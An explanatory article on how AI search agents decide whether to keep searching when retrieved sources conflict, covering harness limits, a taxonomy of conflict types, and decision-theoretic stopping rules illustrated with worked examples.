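# How AI agents decide whether to keep searching when their evidence conflicts

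## Search agents, stopping decisions and kinds of conflict

A search agent is a language model that issues searches, reads the results and decides when to answer. Examples include the web search modes of ChatGPT and Claude, and "deep research" products, which may spend tens of minutes on a report. Before search agents, the usual design was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software ran one search on the user's question, pasted the results into the model's input and had the model answer from them. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from this passive retrieval to active exploration, in which the model plans, writes its own queries and revises them as it reads. An early step was *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method that had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a search.

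Unlike the older design, an agent that can search again has to decide after every result whether to search more or answer. Its stopping rule is whatever determines that choice, and its search depth is the number of searches or page reads it makes before answering. Sources on the open web often disagree, so the agent can easily face this choice while its evidence conflicts.

### The loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop that later studies reuse. Suppose a user asks how many people have visited the International Space Station.

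1. The model receives the question with a short set of instructions and writes out some reasoning.
2. If it finds that it lacks some knowledge, it writes a query between two special markers.
3. The surrounding software detects the closing marker, runs the query and adds the top results to the transcript.
4. The model reasons again over the longer transcript. It then writes either another query, which returns it to step 3, or a final answer between a different pair of markers.

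The run ends when the model writes an answer or has used up a fixed number of actions. *Search-R1* has such a limit, even though its prompt tells the model that it can search as many times as it wants. Step 4 is the important one for the space station question. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google search for this question in which one page gave 258 visitors and another gave 279. An agent with both pages in its transcript can pick a number, report both, open the pages to look for dates, or search again.

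*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that plants one misleading document among truthful records, has a compact notation for the same process. *H*ₜ is the transcript after *t* searches, consisting of the question, the queries and the returned text. A policy π takes *H*ₜ and picks either a new query or "stop". The agent stops after τ searches, within a budget *B*, and an answer rule ρ then turns the final transcript into an answer. Separating π from ρ is useful because an agent can fail at either one. It can stop before it has seen the decisive evidence, or see that evidence and still answer wrongly. A planted document changes only the text that π and ρ act on.

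### What the model decides and what the harness decides

The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and can impose limits on them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the loop that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and determines when the run ends. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation places more of the decision with the model: Claude decides when to search, and Anthropic's software runs the searches and returns the results, repeating this if necessary. The two descriptions are compatible because the loop continues as long as the model requests searches and ends when the model writes an answer or a limit is reached.

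Developers control several such limits. Anthropic lets them cap the number of searches in a turn. Failed searches count towards the cap, and when Claude calls the tool directly, any search beyond the cap returns an error. Anthropic's guide to ordinary use is one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. OpenAI lets developers cap the total number of tool calls a deep research model makes before it returns a result. By default, OpenAI also limits how much text its web search tool can return in a run, which may end a run that needs to inspect many pages.

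Researchers choose these settings in their experiments, and their choices vary widely. The *DRNOISE* harness allowed up to 100 rounds and returned five documents per search, in excerpts of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), which studied agents facing many copies of a false claim, allowed four searches with three passages each. The number of passages matters especially for conflict, because an agent that receives three passages in agreement cannot detect that the fourth would have contradicted them.

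Other harnesses intervene in the decision to stop searching. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) shows the model how many searches it has used and how many remain, and prompts it to judge whether its information is adequate. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), if the model exhausts its budget without having proposed an answer, the harness instructs it to write one from the evidence gathered so far. *T-Search* (2026) locks search once the agent has used 75% of its context budget for a round. It also rejects attempts to finish while at least half of the declared parts of the question remain unresolved, except in the last permitted round.

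A count of searches is hard to interpret because four searches may mean that the agent was satisfied or that the harness, the software running it, cut it off. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) labels each of its eight experimental conditions by who does the stopping. In six, the agent decides, with varying amounts of advice in its prompt. In the other two, the harness can withdraw every action except answering.

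Training shapes the part of the decision that is left to the model. Many search agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Jin and colleagues used an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Such a signal doesn't reflect how the agent used its evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four runs all answer "1945" and earn full reward. One cites two independent sources, another cites three pages that trace back to a single origin, a third ignores conflicting evidence it had retrieved, and the last cites the conflicting evidence as support.

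### Kinds of conflict

Conflicting evidence is retrieved material that supports incompatible answers to the same question. The research literature uses the term somewhat more broadly. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the most common division: retrieved texts can contradict each other, a text can contradict what the model learned in training, and the model's answers from training can contradict each other when a question is rephrased. An agent deciding whether to search again needs finer distinctions, because another search can resolve only some disagreements.

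The simplest conflict is between two sources that give different values for one fact. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, one page says the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* premiered on April 4, 2017, and another says it came out on May 30. Another search can settle this if it reaches primary evidence, meaning the source or records that establish the fact, such as the broadcaster's schedule, rather than pages that repeat a claim about it. Sometimes the agent can also settle a conflict by rereading what it already has. Here, the first page also says the season ended on May 30, which suggests that the second page mistook the end date for the premiere date. Zhao and colleagues ask whether an answer weighs the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency, and in this example checking internal consistency largely resolves the conflict.

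A source can also disagree with what the model remembers. This falls outside the strict definition because only one side is retrieved material, and it may leave no trace in the transcript. *ReCon* (2026) detects such disagreements by asking the question first without any documents, then comparing the model's answer with the documents supplied afterward. Results vary widely on whether models follow their memory or the documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage, with a 2024 study, in which models followed a fluent contrary text 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Another search usually helps because a further source can break the tie, and for any fact that changes, a recent, dated source is better evidence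 than memory.

A conflict is harder to notice when one source states an answer directly and the records that disagree with it must be combined to work out the answer. One *DRNOISE* task asks for the supplier whose safety certification was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on schedule. The truthful records include a vendor directory, certification entries and shipment logs. No record names the correct supplier, but an agent that combines them arrives at Brindle Components. The researchers also planted a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication. No sentence in the records directly contradicts the review, so an agent can notice the conflict only after combining some of them. Resolving it takes more searching and some reasoning, and how much depends on the goal. One late delivery by Orison in March is enough to refute the review, but establishing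 Brindle as the answer requires its full March record and some reason to rule out the other candidates.

Some sources only seem to disagree. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different things, such as company divisions and first car releases. The dataset that *ReCon* draws on has a related category of conflicts, which arise because a word has more than one meaning. Closer reading settles these cases, whereas a new search on the Toyota question is more likely to add a fourth year than to explain the first three. OpenAI's search tool, for instance, supports closer reading by letting reasoning models open a page and look for text within it. The space station figures also only seem to conflict, since 258 was the count in May 2022 and 279 the count in March 2024.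 But one more search may be worthwhile here, because the user presumably wants the current number and a newer page may exist. *DRNOISE* guards against false conflicts by requiring that the planted claim and the records concern the same entities, period and conditions.

Finally, sources may conflict because informed people hold different opinions. No search will settle whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, so once the agent has read enough to see the range of views, it should report the disagreement. Cattan and colleagues put contested research findings in the same category as opinions. That is sensible for a reply based on a fixed set of pages, but an agent that can keep searching might find a larger trial or a systematic review that settles the matter.

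### The taxonomy in *DRAGged into Conflicts*

Cattan and colleagues, most of them at Google, made the most useful attempt to say what an answer should look like in each case. They took 458 questions from existing datasets and collected about nine search results for each. Two annotators classified the relation between the results, and a third reviewed the labels. Each category has its own expected response.

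| Category | Example question | Expected response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | One clear answer, without added doubt or alternatives | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without framing them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Present the debate and summarise the viewpoints neutrally | 115 |
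| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent figure; mention of older ones is optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones | 5 |

The counts reflect the choice of questions, so they don't show how often each kind of conflict occurs on the web. Only five cases involve misinformation. The researchers suggest that misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines demote it. This rarity is also why most experiments on false sources, including *DRNOISE* and *EchoSpec*, have to plant them. The taxonomy doesn't cover disagreement with the model's own memory.

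Models from 2024 and 2025 were only moderately accurate at telling the categories apart, ranging from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an ordinary prompt, between 59.4% and 68.3% of responses took the expected form, and supplying the correct category raised this by 24 points on average. The largest gain was for conflicting opinions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode went from 36.2% to 87.9%. Evidently, those models could write the right kind of reply but often failed to recognize which kind was needed. Current models may well do better.

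The taxonomy does not cover stopping decisions, as Cattan and colleagues acknowledge. Their models received a fixed set of results and could not search again, and the paper lists when to seek additional evidence as an open challenge. An agent that can search again must still identify the kind of conflict before it knows whether another search is worthwhile. The *Prison Break* and Toyota cases look alike in a list of snippets, where each appears as two or three pages with two or three dates, but one calls for a better source and the other for a closer reading of the pages already found.

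### Conflicting results and useless results

A useless result has no bearing on the answer. In their study of failing tools, Zhang and colleagues created such results by replacing what the search returned with a paragraph from another question's documents. Useless results also occur naturally and can be on topic. A Google search for where peaches come from returned pages on their origin in China, along with one person's opinion that the best peaches come from a farm in Placerville, California. Cattan and colleagues don't count this as a conflict, since the opinion doesn't answer the question. They also don't count a page saying the Titanic anchored at Queenstown on April 11, though the ship set sail on April 10 and a hasty reader might think the dates conflict.

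Useless results and conflicting results bear on the decision to stop in different ways. A single useless result is weak evidence that the source has failed, since a reworded query may succeed. A long unbroken run of them is a good reason to give up on the source and either answer with the evidence already found or decline to answer. A conflicting result suggests that at least one of the agent's sources is wrong or that the agent has misread the question, and in several of the cases above the remedy is to search further. Stopping early may therefore be good behavior in a study of useless results but a mistake when the study is about contradiction.

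Research often doesn't separate useless search results from conflicting ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces a benchmark that mixes ambiguous questions, misinformation and irrelevant documents. The mixture is realistic, but an overall score cannot show which of the three a system handled badly. Complaints that agents search too much and complaints that they search too little can both be correct if one is about useless results and the other is about conflicting ones.

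Escalating verification means searching more, or checking better sources, because the evidence conflicts. It is clearly the right response to the supplier question and a waste of effort on the question of human nature. In the cases in between, whether disagreement should lengthen the search depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more observation, before subtracting the effort of obtaining it. Early evidence on whether disagreement does lengthen agents' searches is discouraging. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task on the truthful records and 4.5 after the researchers added a single false page.

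## When one more search is worth its cost

Another search takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the answer enough. Decision theorists worked out how to estimate that improvement in advance decades before search agents existed. The estimate depends on the agent's credence in each answer (the probability it gives that answer based on its evidence so far), the reliability of the next source, and the utility of a right or wrong decision. Utility is how much an outcome is worth, on a scale that can also measure the cost of searching. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) illustrate the need for a common scale with a document that costs £5 of an analyst's time to read and would save £200 in litigation if relevant. The document is worth reading if its chance of being relevant is above 2.5%.

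### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose an agent could learn the truth for certain before it answered. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better it would do on average:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ *u*(*a*, ω) ] − maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, ω) ]

Here ω is the unknown truth, *a* is an action such as giving a particular answer, and *u* is the utility of that action when ω is the truth. E is an average weighted by the agent's current credences. In the first term the agent learns ω before picking the best action, while in the second it has to pick a single action now. Fletcher and Stevenson trace the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Howard's example was a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The most it should pay a spy to reveal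 the lowest rival bid is the EVPI of that bid.

Real sources make mistakes, so an agent deciding whether to search needs the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, ω) | *y* ] ] − maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, ω) ]

The new symbol *y* is the content of the next source. Before searching, the agent works out what it would believe and which action would be best for each thing the source might contain. It averages the resulting payoffs, weighted by how likely each *y* is, and subtracts the payoff it expects from acting now. EVSI can't exceed EVPI, so if even certainty would be worth less than the cost of a search, the agent can stop without considering how good the next source is.

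These formulas measure value as a gain in expected utility, a definition that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* attributes to Raiffa and Schlaifer. The paper attributes another definition to Howard, based on the highest price one should pay for the information. It advises against using the utility definition to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The two definitions agree if utility is money, or anything else that adds up the same way, as in the examples below.

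Both formulas give zero when the same action is best regardless of what the agent might learn, because information has value only if it could change the decision. A page can be accurate, relevant and new to the agent but not worth opening if the agent would give the same answer after reading it.

### Why free evidence should never hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson as forerunners of the proof.

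An agent that reads a free page can still give the answer it had planned, and if it always did so, it would do as well on average as if it had never looked. It changes its answer only when the page makes another one look better. Reading the page therefore can't lower its expected payoff, and raises it if there is any chance that the page will make a different answer strictly better. In the notation above, the average of the maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

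The theorem assumes that the agent chooses whatever maximizes its expected utility and revises its credences by Bayes' rule, giving each piece of evidence the weight its reliability warrants. It also assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the facts that determine the payoff and has no cost of any kind. Wheeler writes that the usual reply to apparent counterexamples is that they involve a hidden cost of learning. For a search agent, one such cost is space, because each page takes up some of the limited text a model can process at once.

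Language models may well violate the assumption about Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent reads one source with an 80% chance of being right, then a free one with a 60% chance. An ideal reasoner would keep its first answer whatever the second source contained, and would be right 80% of the time. An agent that always believes the last page it read would be right only 60% of the time. Real models may not be that credulous, but in the 2024 study mentioned earlier they nearly always followed a fluent contrary text. If such texts are less reliable than what the model already believed, more reading can make its answers worse, and Good's theorem doesn't rule this out.

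### A worked example

Suppose that in the *Prison Break* question, the agent has narrowed the premiere date to April 4 or May 30, and the two are equally likely. Each source gives one of these dates and is right with probability 0.8. The sources err independently, which would not be true of pages that copy each other. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so the agent's expected score is its probability of being right.

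With no sources, that chance is 0.50. Reading one source raises it to 0.80, so the first source is worth 0.30. Suppose that source gives April 4.

Now consider a second source of the same quality. It agrees with the first if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In that case, credence in April 4 rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.941. With probability 0.32 the second source gives May 30 instead. The two sources then cancel out, and credence falls to 0.50. Averaging over the two possibilities gives the agent's chance of being right after the second source:

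0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80

This is the same chance as before, so the second source is worth nothing if the agent looks one step ahead. It could change the agent's confidence, but it would never give the agent a reason to prefer May 30, because at worst the two dates would tie and April 4 would still be as good an answer as any.

Suppose the agent reads the second source anyway and it gives May 30. A third source would now break the tie, raising the agent's credence in whichever date it gives from 0.50 to 0.80. The third source is therefore worth 0.30, although it is no more reliable than the second, which was worth nothing.

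The table gives the one-step values at each stage. Its last column is for a stronger source that is right with probability 0.95, such as the broadcaster's own schedule.

| Sources read so far | Credence in the leading answer | EVPI | Value of another 0.80 source | Value of a 0.95 source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two that agree | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 |
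| Two that disagree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The last two columns follow a simple rule. Suppose there are two possible answers with these payoffs, the agent's credence in its leading answer is *b*, and a source is right with probability *r* (at least 0.5). The source is worth *r* − *b* if *r* is above *b*, and nothing otherwise. This is because the agent will adopt the source's date only if the source is more reliable than its current answer, which raises its chance of being right from *b* to *r*. If the source is less reliable, the agent will keep its current answer whatever date the source gives.

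### What conflict does to the calculation

The first and last rows of the table differ only in what the agent has read. In this example, two equally good sources that disagree put the agent back where it started. If the first search was worth its cost, another one is too, as long as the cost of searching and the quality of the sources haven't changed.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) reviews proofs that, under some restrictions on the problem, information adds the most expected utility when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options. Evenly matched evidence leaves the agent indifferent between the two dates, so a little more evidence is enough to decide between them.

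Uneven conflict has a weaker effect. If two ordinary sources give April 4 and one gives May 30, the May 30 source cancels one of the others, and the agent's credence in April 4 is 0.80, the same as after a single source. Looking one step ahead, another ordinary page is again worth nothing. Similarly, if the broadcaster's schedule gives April 4 and an ordinary page gives May 30, credence in April 4 drops from 0.95 to about 0.83. That still exceeds the reliability of an ordinary page, so reading another wouldn't change the answer. A second source as good as the schedule would be worth about 0.12. The agent should therefore respond to how far the disagreement has lowered its credence, rather than to the mere fact that two pages differ.

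An agent that looks only one step ahead can also stop before it finds a conflict. After one source, it assigns no value to a second, so it stops if searching has any cost. But there is a 32% chance that the second source would have disagreed with the first, which would have made a third well worth reading. Looking several steps ahead can avoid this mistake, because the agent then counts the possible value of a third search when deciding whether to run the second.

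Search tools lessen the problem by returning several pages at once. If one search returns three independent sources of this quality, there is a 48% chance that they won't all agree, in which case the agent finds the disagreement without having decided to look for it. So when researchers place a false page among the results in an experiment, having no reason to look for a conflict doesn't excuse an agent that retrieves both sides and stops anyway.

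### Harder cases

Suppose the two ordinary sources disagree and the only page left is a quiz site that is as likely to be wrong as right. The agent has a 0.50 chance of answering correctly whether or not it reads the page, so the value of reading it is 0.50 − 0.50, or zero. Conflict makes good evidence more valuable, and perfect information would be worth 0.50 here because the agent is as uncertain as it can be, but this page provides none.

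Disagreement can be a sign that the available sources are poor. Suppose the agent thinks two cases are equally likely: every page is right 80% of the time, or every page is no better than chance. Two pages would disagree 32% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so after seeing a conflict the agent should lower its estimate of the next page's reliability from 0.65 to about 0.62. A third page is then worth about 0.12, much less than the 0.30 it would be worth if the agent knew that pages were right 80% of the time. It is still worth more than the second page, which was worth zero under these assumptions too.

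The agent's uncertainty may also be irrelevant to what the user needs. If the user only wants to know whether the season had started by the end of June 2017, the answer is yes on either date. EVPI is then zero even if the agent considers both dates equally likely, so an agent that searched whenever its sources disagreed would waste effort. In practice, this can be difficult to judge because the agent often has to guess what the user will do with the answer. If the user asks for the date itself, the disagreement matters.

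Suppose the agent can consult the broadcaster's schedule, which costs more than an ordinary page. After a conflict, the schedule is worth 0.45 and an ordinary page 0.30, so on a one-step comparison the schedule is the better choice if its extra cost is less than 0.15. If an ordinary page costs 0.02 and the schedule costs 0.10, their net gains are 0.28 and 0.35, and the agent should consult the schedule. If the schedule costs 0.20 instead, its net gain falls to 0.25 and the ordinary page is the better choice.

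The schedule can be worth checking even when nothing conflicts. After one ordinary source, checking it is worth 0.15, whereas a second ordinary source is worth nothing. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore accept a cost of up to 0.15 to check the schedule, with a 23% chance of finding that it contradicts the first source. Much of the case for escalating verification thus depends on which sources are available, because a better source can justify a search when another page of the same kind can't.

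### Stopping a document review

Fletcher and Stevenson applied the theory to technology-assisted review, in which software ranks a large collection of documents and a person reads down the list. Lawyers use it to find documents for a lawsuit, and medical researchers use it to find studies. Existing stopping rules mostly aim for a target level of recall, the share of relevant documents that the reviewer has found. Fletcher and Stevenson instead calculated whether further reading was likely to improve the decision that the review was meant to inform.

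In their model the reviewer chooses between acting as if some condition holds and acting as if it doesn't. Correct choices bring a benefit *B* when the condition holds and *G* when it doesn't. The losses are *L*g for missing a condition that holds and *L*r for acting on one that doesn't. If *b* is the reviewer's credence that the condition holds, then

EVPI = min( *b*(*B* + *L*g), (1 − *b*)(*G* + *L*r) )

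The reviewer reads the next document if ρ × EVPI > *c*, where ρ is the probability that the document contains decision-relevant evidence, EVPI is the expected value of perfect information, and *c* is the cost of reading the document. In the balanced version of the experiment, a right decision earned 0.25 and a wrong one lost 0.25, so EVPI at even odds was also 0.25. With a reading cost of 0.001, the reviewer would therefore read another document if it had more than a 0.4% chance of containing relevant evidence.

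In one test, a reviewer had to advise whether to file a patent application or abandon it because of prior art, meaning earlier publications that show the invention isn't new. One relevant document settles the question, so the reviewer stops after finding it. Each irrelevant document makes it seem less likely that prior art exists, especially if the software had ranked that document as likely to be relevant. The test set had 500 applications with prior art in the collection and 500 without.

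The other test concerned medical reviews, where evidence accumulates. In each of 68 decisions, reviewers had to choose whether to adopt a diagnostic test, which was the right choice if it detected more than 75% of true cases. Each document read carried a penalty of 0.0001. The results below are for the balanced payoffs, and net utility is the average payoff minus the reading penalty.

| Stopping method | Patents: documents read | Patents: right decisions | Patents: net utility | Medical: documents read | Medical: right decisions | Medical: net utility |
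|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (value of the next document) | 5.9 | 91.8% | 0.203 | 618 | 86.8% | 0.122 |
| Smooth (averages ρ over the next several) | 3.3 | 92.4% | 0.209 | 585 | 85.3% | 0.118 |
| Batch (commits to reading the next several) | 19.1 | 95.0% | 0.206 | 621 | 88.2% | 0.129 |
| Fixed number of documents | 100 | 95.8% | 0.129 | 100 | 75.0% | 0.115 |
| QBCB (statistical guarantee of recall) | 2,148 | 100% | −1.898 | 453 | 73.5% | 0.072 |
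| GRLStop (trained to reach target recall) | 31.1 | 94.6% | 0.192 | 6,012 | 100% | −0.351 |

QBCB made every patent decision correctly, but its reading cost far more than a correct decision could earn. The Greedy rule got about 8% of decisions wrong and still did much better overall. That ranking depends on how much reading costs and how much harm a wrong decision does. If a wrong patent decision were ruinous, reading 2,000 documents might be sensible.

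In their rule, Fletcher and Stevenson present ρ × EVPI as an upper limit on the value of one document, but in the patent model the true value can be higher. While the reviewer leans toward filing, EVPI equals *b*(*B* + *L*g), which already includes the probability *b* that prior art exists. The next document can be relevant only if prior art exists, so ρ also includes *b*, and multiplying ρ by EVPI counts *b* twice. When *b* is 0.25, the document is worth four times ρ × EVPI. The rule can therefore stop the search too early. The measured payoffs are still valid because they come from the decisions actually reached, but a corrected rule might improve on them.

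The medical test is the closer match to a search agent with conflicting sources. Some studies may put a diagnostic test above the 75% mark and others below it. This disagreement keeps credence near the point of indifference and EVPI high, so the rule favors further reading. Fletcher and Stevenson do not report separate results for cases where studies disagreed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from responding to conflict.

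Batch did better than Greedy on the medical decisions, and the gap was wider when the reviewer required strong evidence before adopting a test (0.223 against 0.188). Fletcher and Stevenson suggest that one study may be too little to justify reading it, while a group of them could change the decision. This resembles the second *Prison Break* source, which has no value unless a third might follow. Batch and Smooth use the same inequality, so for a given group size they differ only in that Batch reads the whole group before reconsidering. But when weak evidence was enough to adopt a test, reading 100 documents without calculating whether to continue scored higher than Batch (0.236 against 0.196).

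These reviewers had advantages that a search agent lacks. The ranking was fixed, the payoffs were known, and Fletcher and Stevenson estimated ρ from training data with the relevant documents already labeled. A search agent writes its own queries, so the chance that the next result will be useful depends partly on the query. The agent would have to estimate that chance for a query it may never have tried.

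## Where the line between searching and answering falls

The one-step calculation gave the second *Prison Break* source no value because it ignores the option of searching again if the sources disagree. Dynamic programming takes that option into account by finding the best decision at the last possible search, using that to find the best decision one search earlier, and so on back to the present. With two possible answers, the method comes down to one equation:

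V(*b*) = max{ max(*b*, 1 − *b*), E[ V(*b*′) ] − *c* }

Here *b* is the agent's credence in April 4, *c* is the penalty for a search, and *b*′ is the credence after the next source. V(*b*) is the expected score of an agent with credence *b* that decides optimally from then on. The agent can answer now with the likelier date, for an expected score of max(*b*, 1 − *b*), or take the penalty for a search and then choose again with credence *b*′. The line between searching and answering falls at the credence where the two options have the same expected score. Further options, such as asking the user, would add terms to the outer maximum.

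### Planning two searches ahead

Suppose that in the earlier *Prison Break* question, each search returns one source, and each source is independently right with probability 0.8. The agent has read one source, which gave April 4, and each further search carries a penalty of 0.05. To decide whether to read a second source, the agent first works out what it would do after reading it.

1. If the second source gives May 30, credence falls to 0.50. Answering would score 0.50, while reading a third source and then answering would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The agent should read the third source.
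2. If the second source gives April 4, credence rises to 0.941. At this price more reading isn't worthwhile, so the agent should answer.
3. Reading the second source is therefore worth 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.83. Answering now is worth 0.80, so the agent should search.

This plan raises the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.896. It always uses one search and uses a second 32% of the time, for an average of 1.32 searches. The gain of 0.096 outweighs the cost of searching as long as each search costs less than 0.096 / 1.32, or about 0.073.

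If the penalty for a search is more than that value but less than 0.30, the agent should answer after one source. But if it has already read two sources that disagree, it should read a third.

A cap on searches also affects when an agent should stop. If the agent has only one search left after the first source, a second source is worth nothing, because the agent couldn't search for a tie-breaker if the two disagreed. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) cites a related older result that when people know the maximum number of observations, they should require less evidence before deciding as they approach it. Some early stopping in a tightly capped experiment may therefore be sensible, provided the agent knows about the cap.

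### Wald's test and the required lead

During the Second World War, statisticians faced the problem of when to stop collecting evidence. The standard way to compare two naval projectile designs was to fire a fixed number of paired rounds, perhaps a thousand. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see which design was better much sooner. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis took the problem to Abraham Wald, who published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

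Wald's test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Sampling continues until the ratio crosses one of two fixed limits. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

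Wald started from the error rates the experimenter would tolerate. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead assigned penalties to wrong actions and to sampling, and solved for the best policy. They gave explicit solutions for a choice between two actions when every observation carries the same penalty, as in the *Prison Break* example.

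The solution is simple in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the credence in one date divided by the credence in the other. A source that is right with probability 0.8 multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it moves the log odds by ln 4, or about 1.39, towards the date it gives. Two sources that disagree cancel out, so three sources for April 4 and one for May 30 give the same log odds as two for April 4 and none for May 30. Only the size of the lead matters, and the agent should stop when one date is ahead by a fixed number of sources, however many it has read.

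Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, state the rule for two answers as a formula:

required lead = ln( (1 − δ) / δ ) / ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ), rounded up

Here, *p* is the reliability of each source and 1 − δ is the credence the agent wants before it answers. If the agent wants 90% credence and its sources are right 80% of the time, the formula gives 1.58, so it needs a lead of two. If the sources are right only 60% of the time, it needs a lead of six, which takes about 25 searches on average.

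Given its search cost, an agent can choose the lead that maximizes its expected score. The table shows the best choice in the *Prison Break* example.

| Required lead | Credence at stopping | Average number of searches | Best when a search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.073 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.94 | 0.023 to 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.85 | 0.0065 to 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 6.61 | 0.0017 to 0.0065 |

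The upper limit for a lead of two is still 0.073, because a third source that breaks a tie returns the agent to a lead of one, where it faces the same decision as after the first source. A fourth source is therefore worth reading if the second was.

Reading five sources and going with the majority would give the right date 94.2% of the time. Requiring a lead of two does almost as well with an average of 2.94 searches, because the agent keeps searching only when the sources disagree. The first two sources agree in 68% of cases, and the agent stops there. It stops after four in another 22% of cases and needs six or more in the remaining 10%.

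An agent that updates by Bayes' rule doesn't fool itself by searching until one date is ahead, the way a researcher can by collecting data until a result looks significant. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, explains that the stopping rule depends only on data the agent has already seen, so it doesn't affect the agent's credences. A lead of two gives a credence of 0.941 whether the agent was waiting for that lead or ran out of time. But the agent must count every source it read, including those that went against its answer.

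Many questions have more than two candidate answers. Suppose there are five possible dates, all equally likely at first, and a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the four wrong ones. Two sources that agree now justify a credence of 0.985 instead of 0.941, because independent errors would rarely land on the same date. Huang and colleagues study a related problem, in which a language model answers the same question repeatedly and software must decide when its most frequent answer is clear. Computing the exact probabilities takes time that grows with the factorial of the number of answers. They prove that if the software counts only the most common answer, the runner-up and everything else combined, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as under the exact calculation when the required confidence approaches certainty. This is encouraging for an agent with three or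 four conflicting dates, but their method identifies the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong.

### When disagreement casts doubt on the sources

The fixed lead is optimal only if the agent knows how reliable its sources are. If it doesn't, a conflict should also lower its estimate of their reliability, and a long tie should lower it much further. Suppose every available page is 90% reliable or every one is 60% reliable, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Before reading anything, it expects a reliability of 75%. Two pages disagree 18% of the time in the first case and 48% of the time in the second. After one disagreement, the probability of the first case is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%, and expected reliability falls to 68.2%.

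The two dates are equally likely at that point, so a third source is worth 0.682 − 0.50 = 0.182. It would have been worth 0.25 if the agent had known from the start that reliability was 0.75. The value of another source keeps falling if the tie persists.

| Sources for each date | Chance the sources are the good kind | Expected reliability | One-step value of the next source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.250 |
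| 1 and 1 | 27% | 0.682 | 0.182 |
| 2 and 2 | 12% | 0.637 | 0.137 |
| 3 and 3 | 5% | 0.615 | 0.115 |
| Many and equally many | close to 0% | 0.600 | 0.100 |

An agent that loses 0.12 per search and looks only one step ahead should keep searching when its sources are tied at one each or two each, but stop at three each. If it knew the sources' reliability was 0.75, it would never stop at a tie, because the next source would always be worth 0.25. Uncertainty about the sources' reliability is therefore a reason to end a long, inconclusive search, but only a weak reason to stop at the first contradiction.

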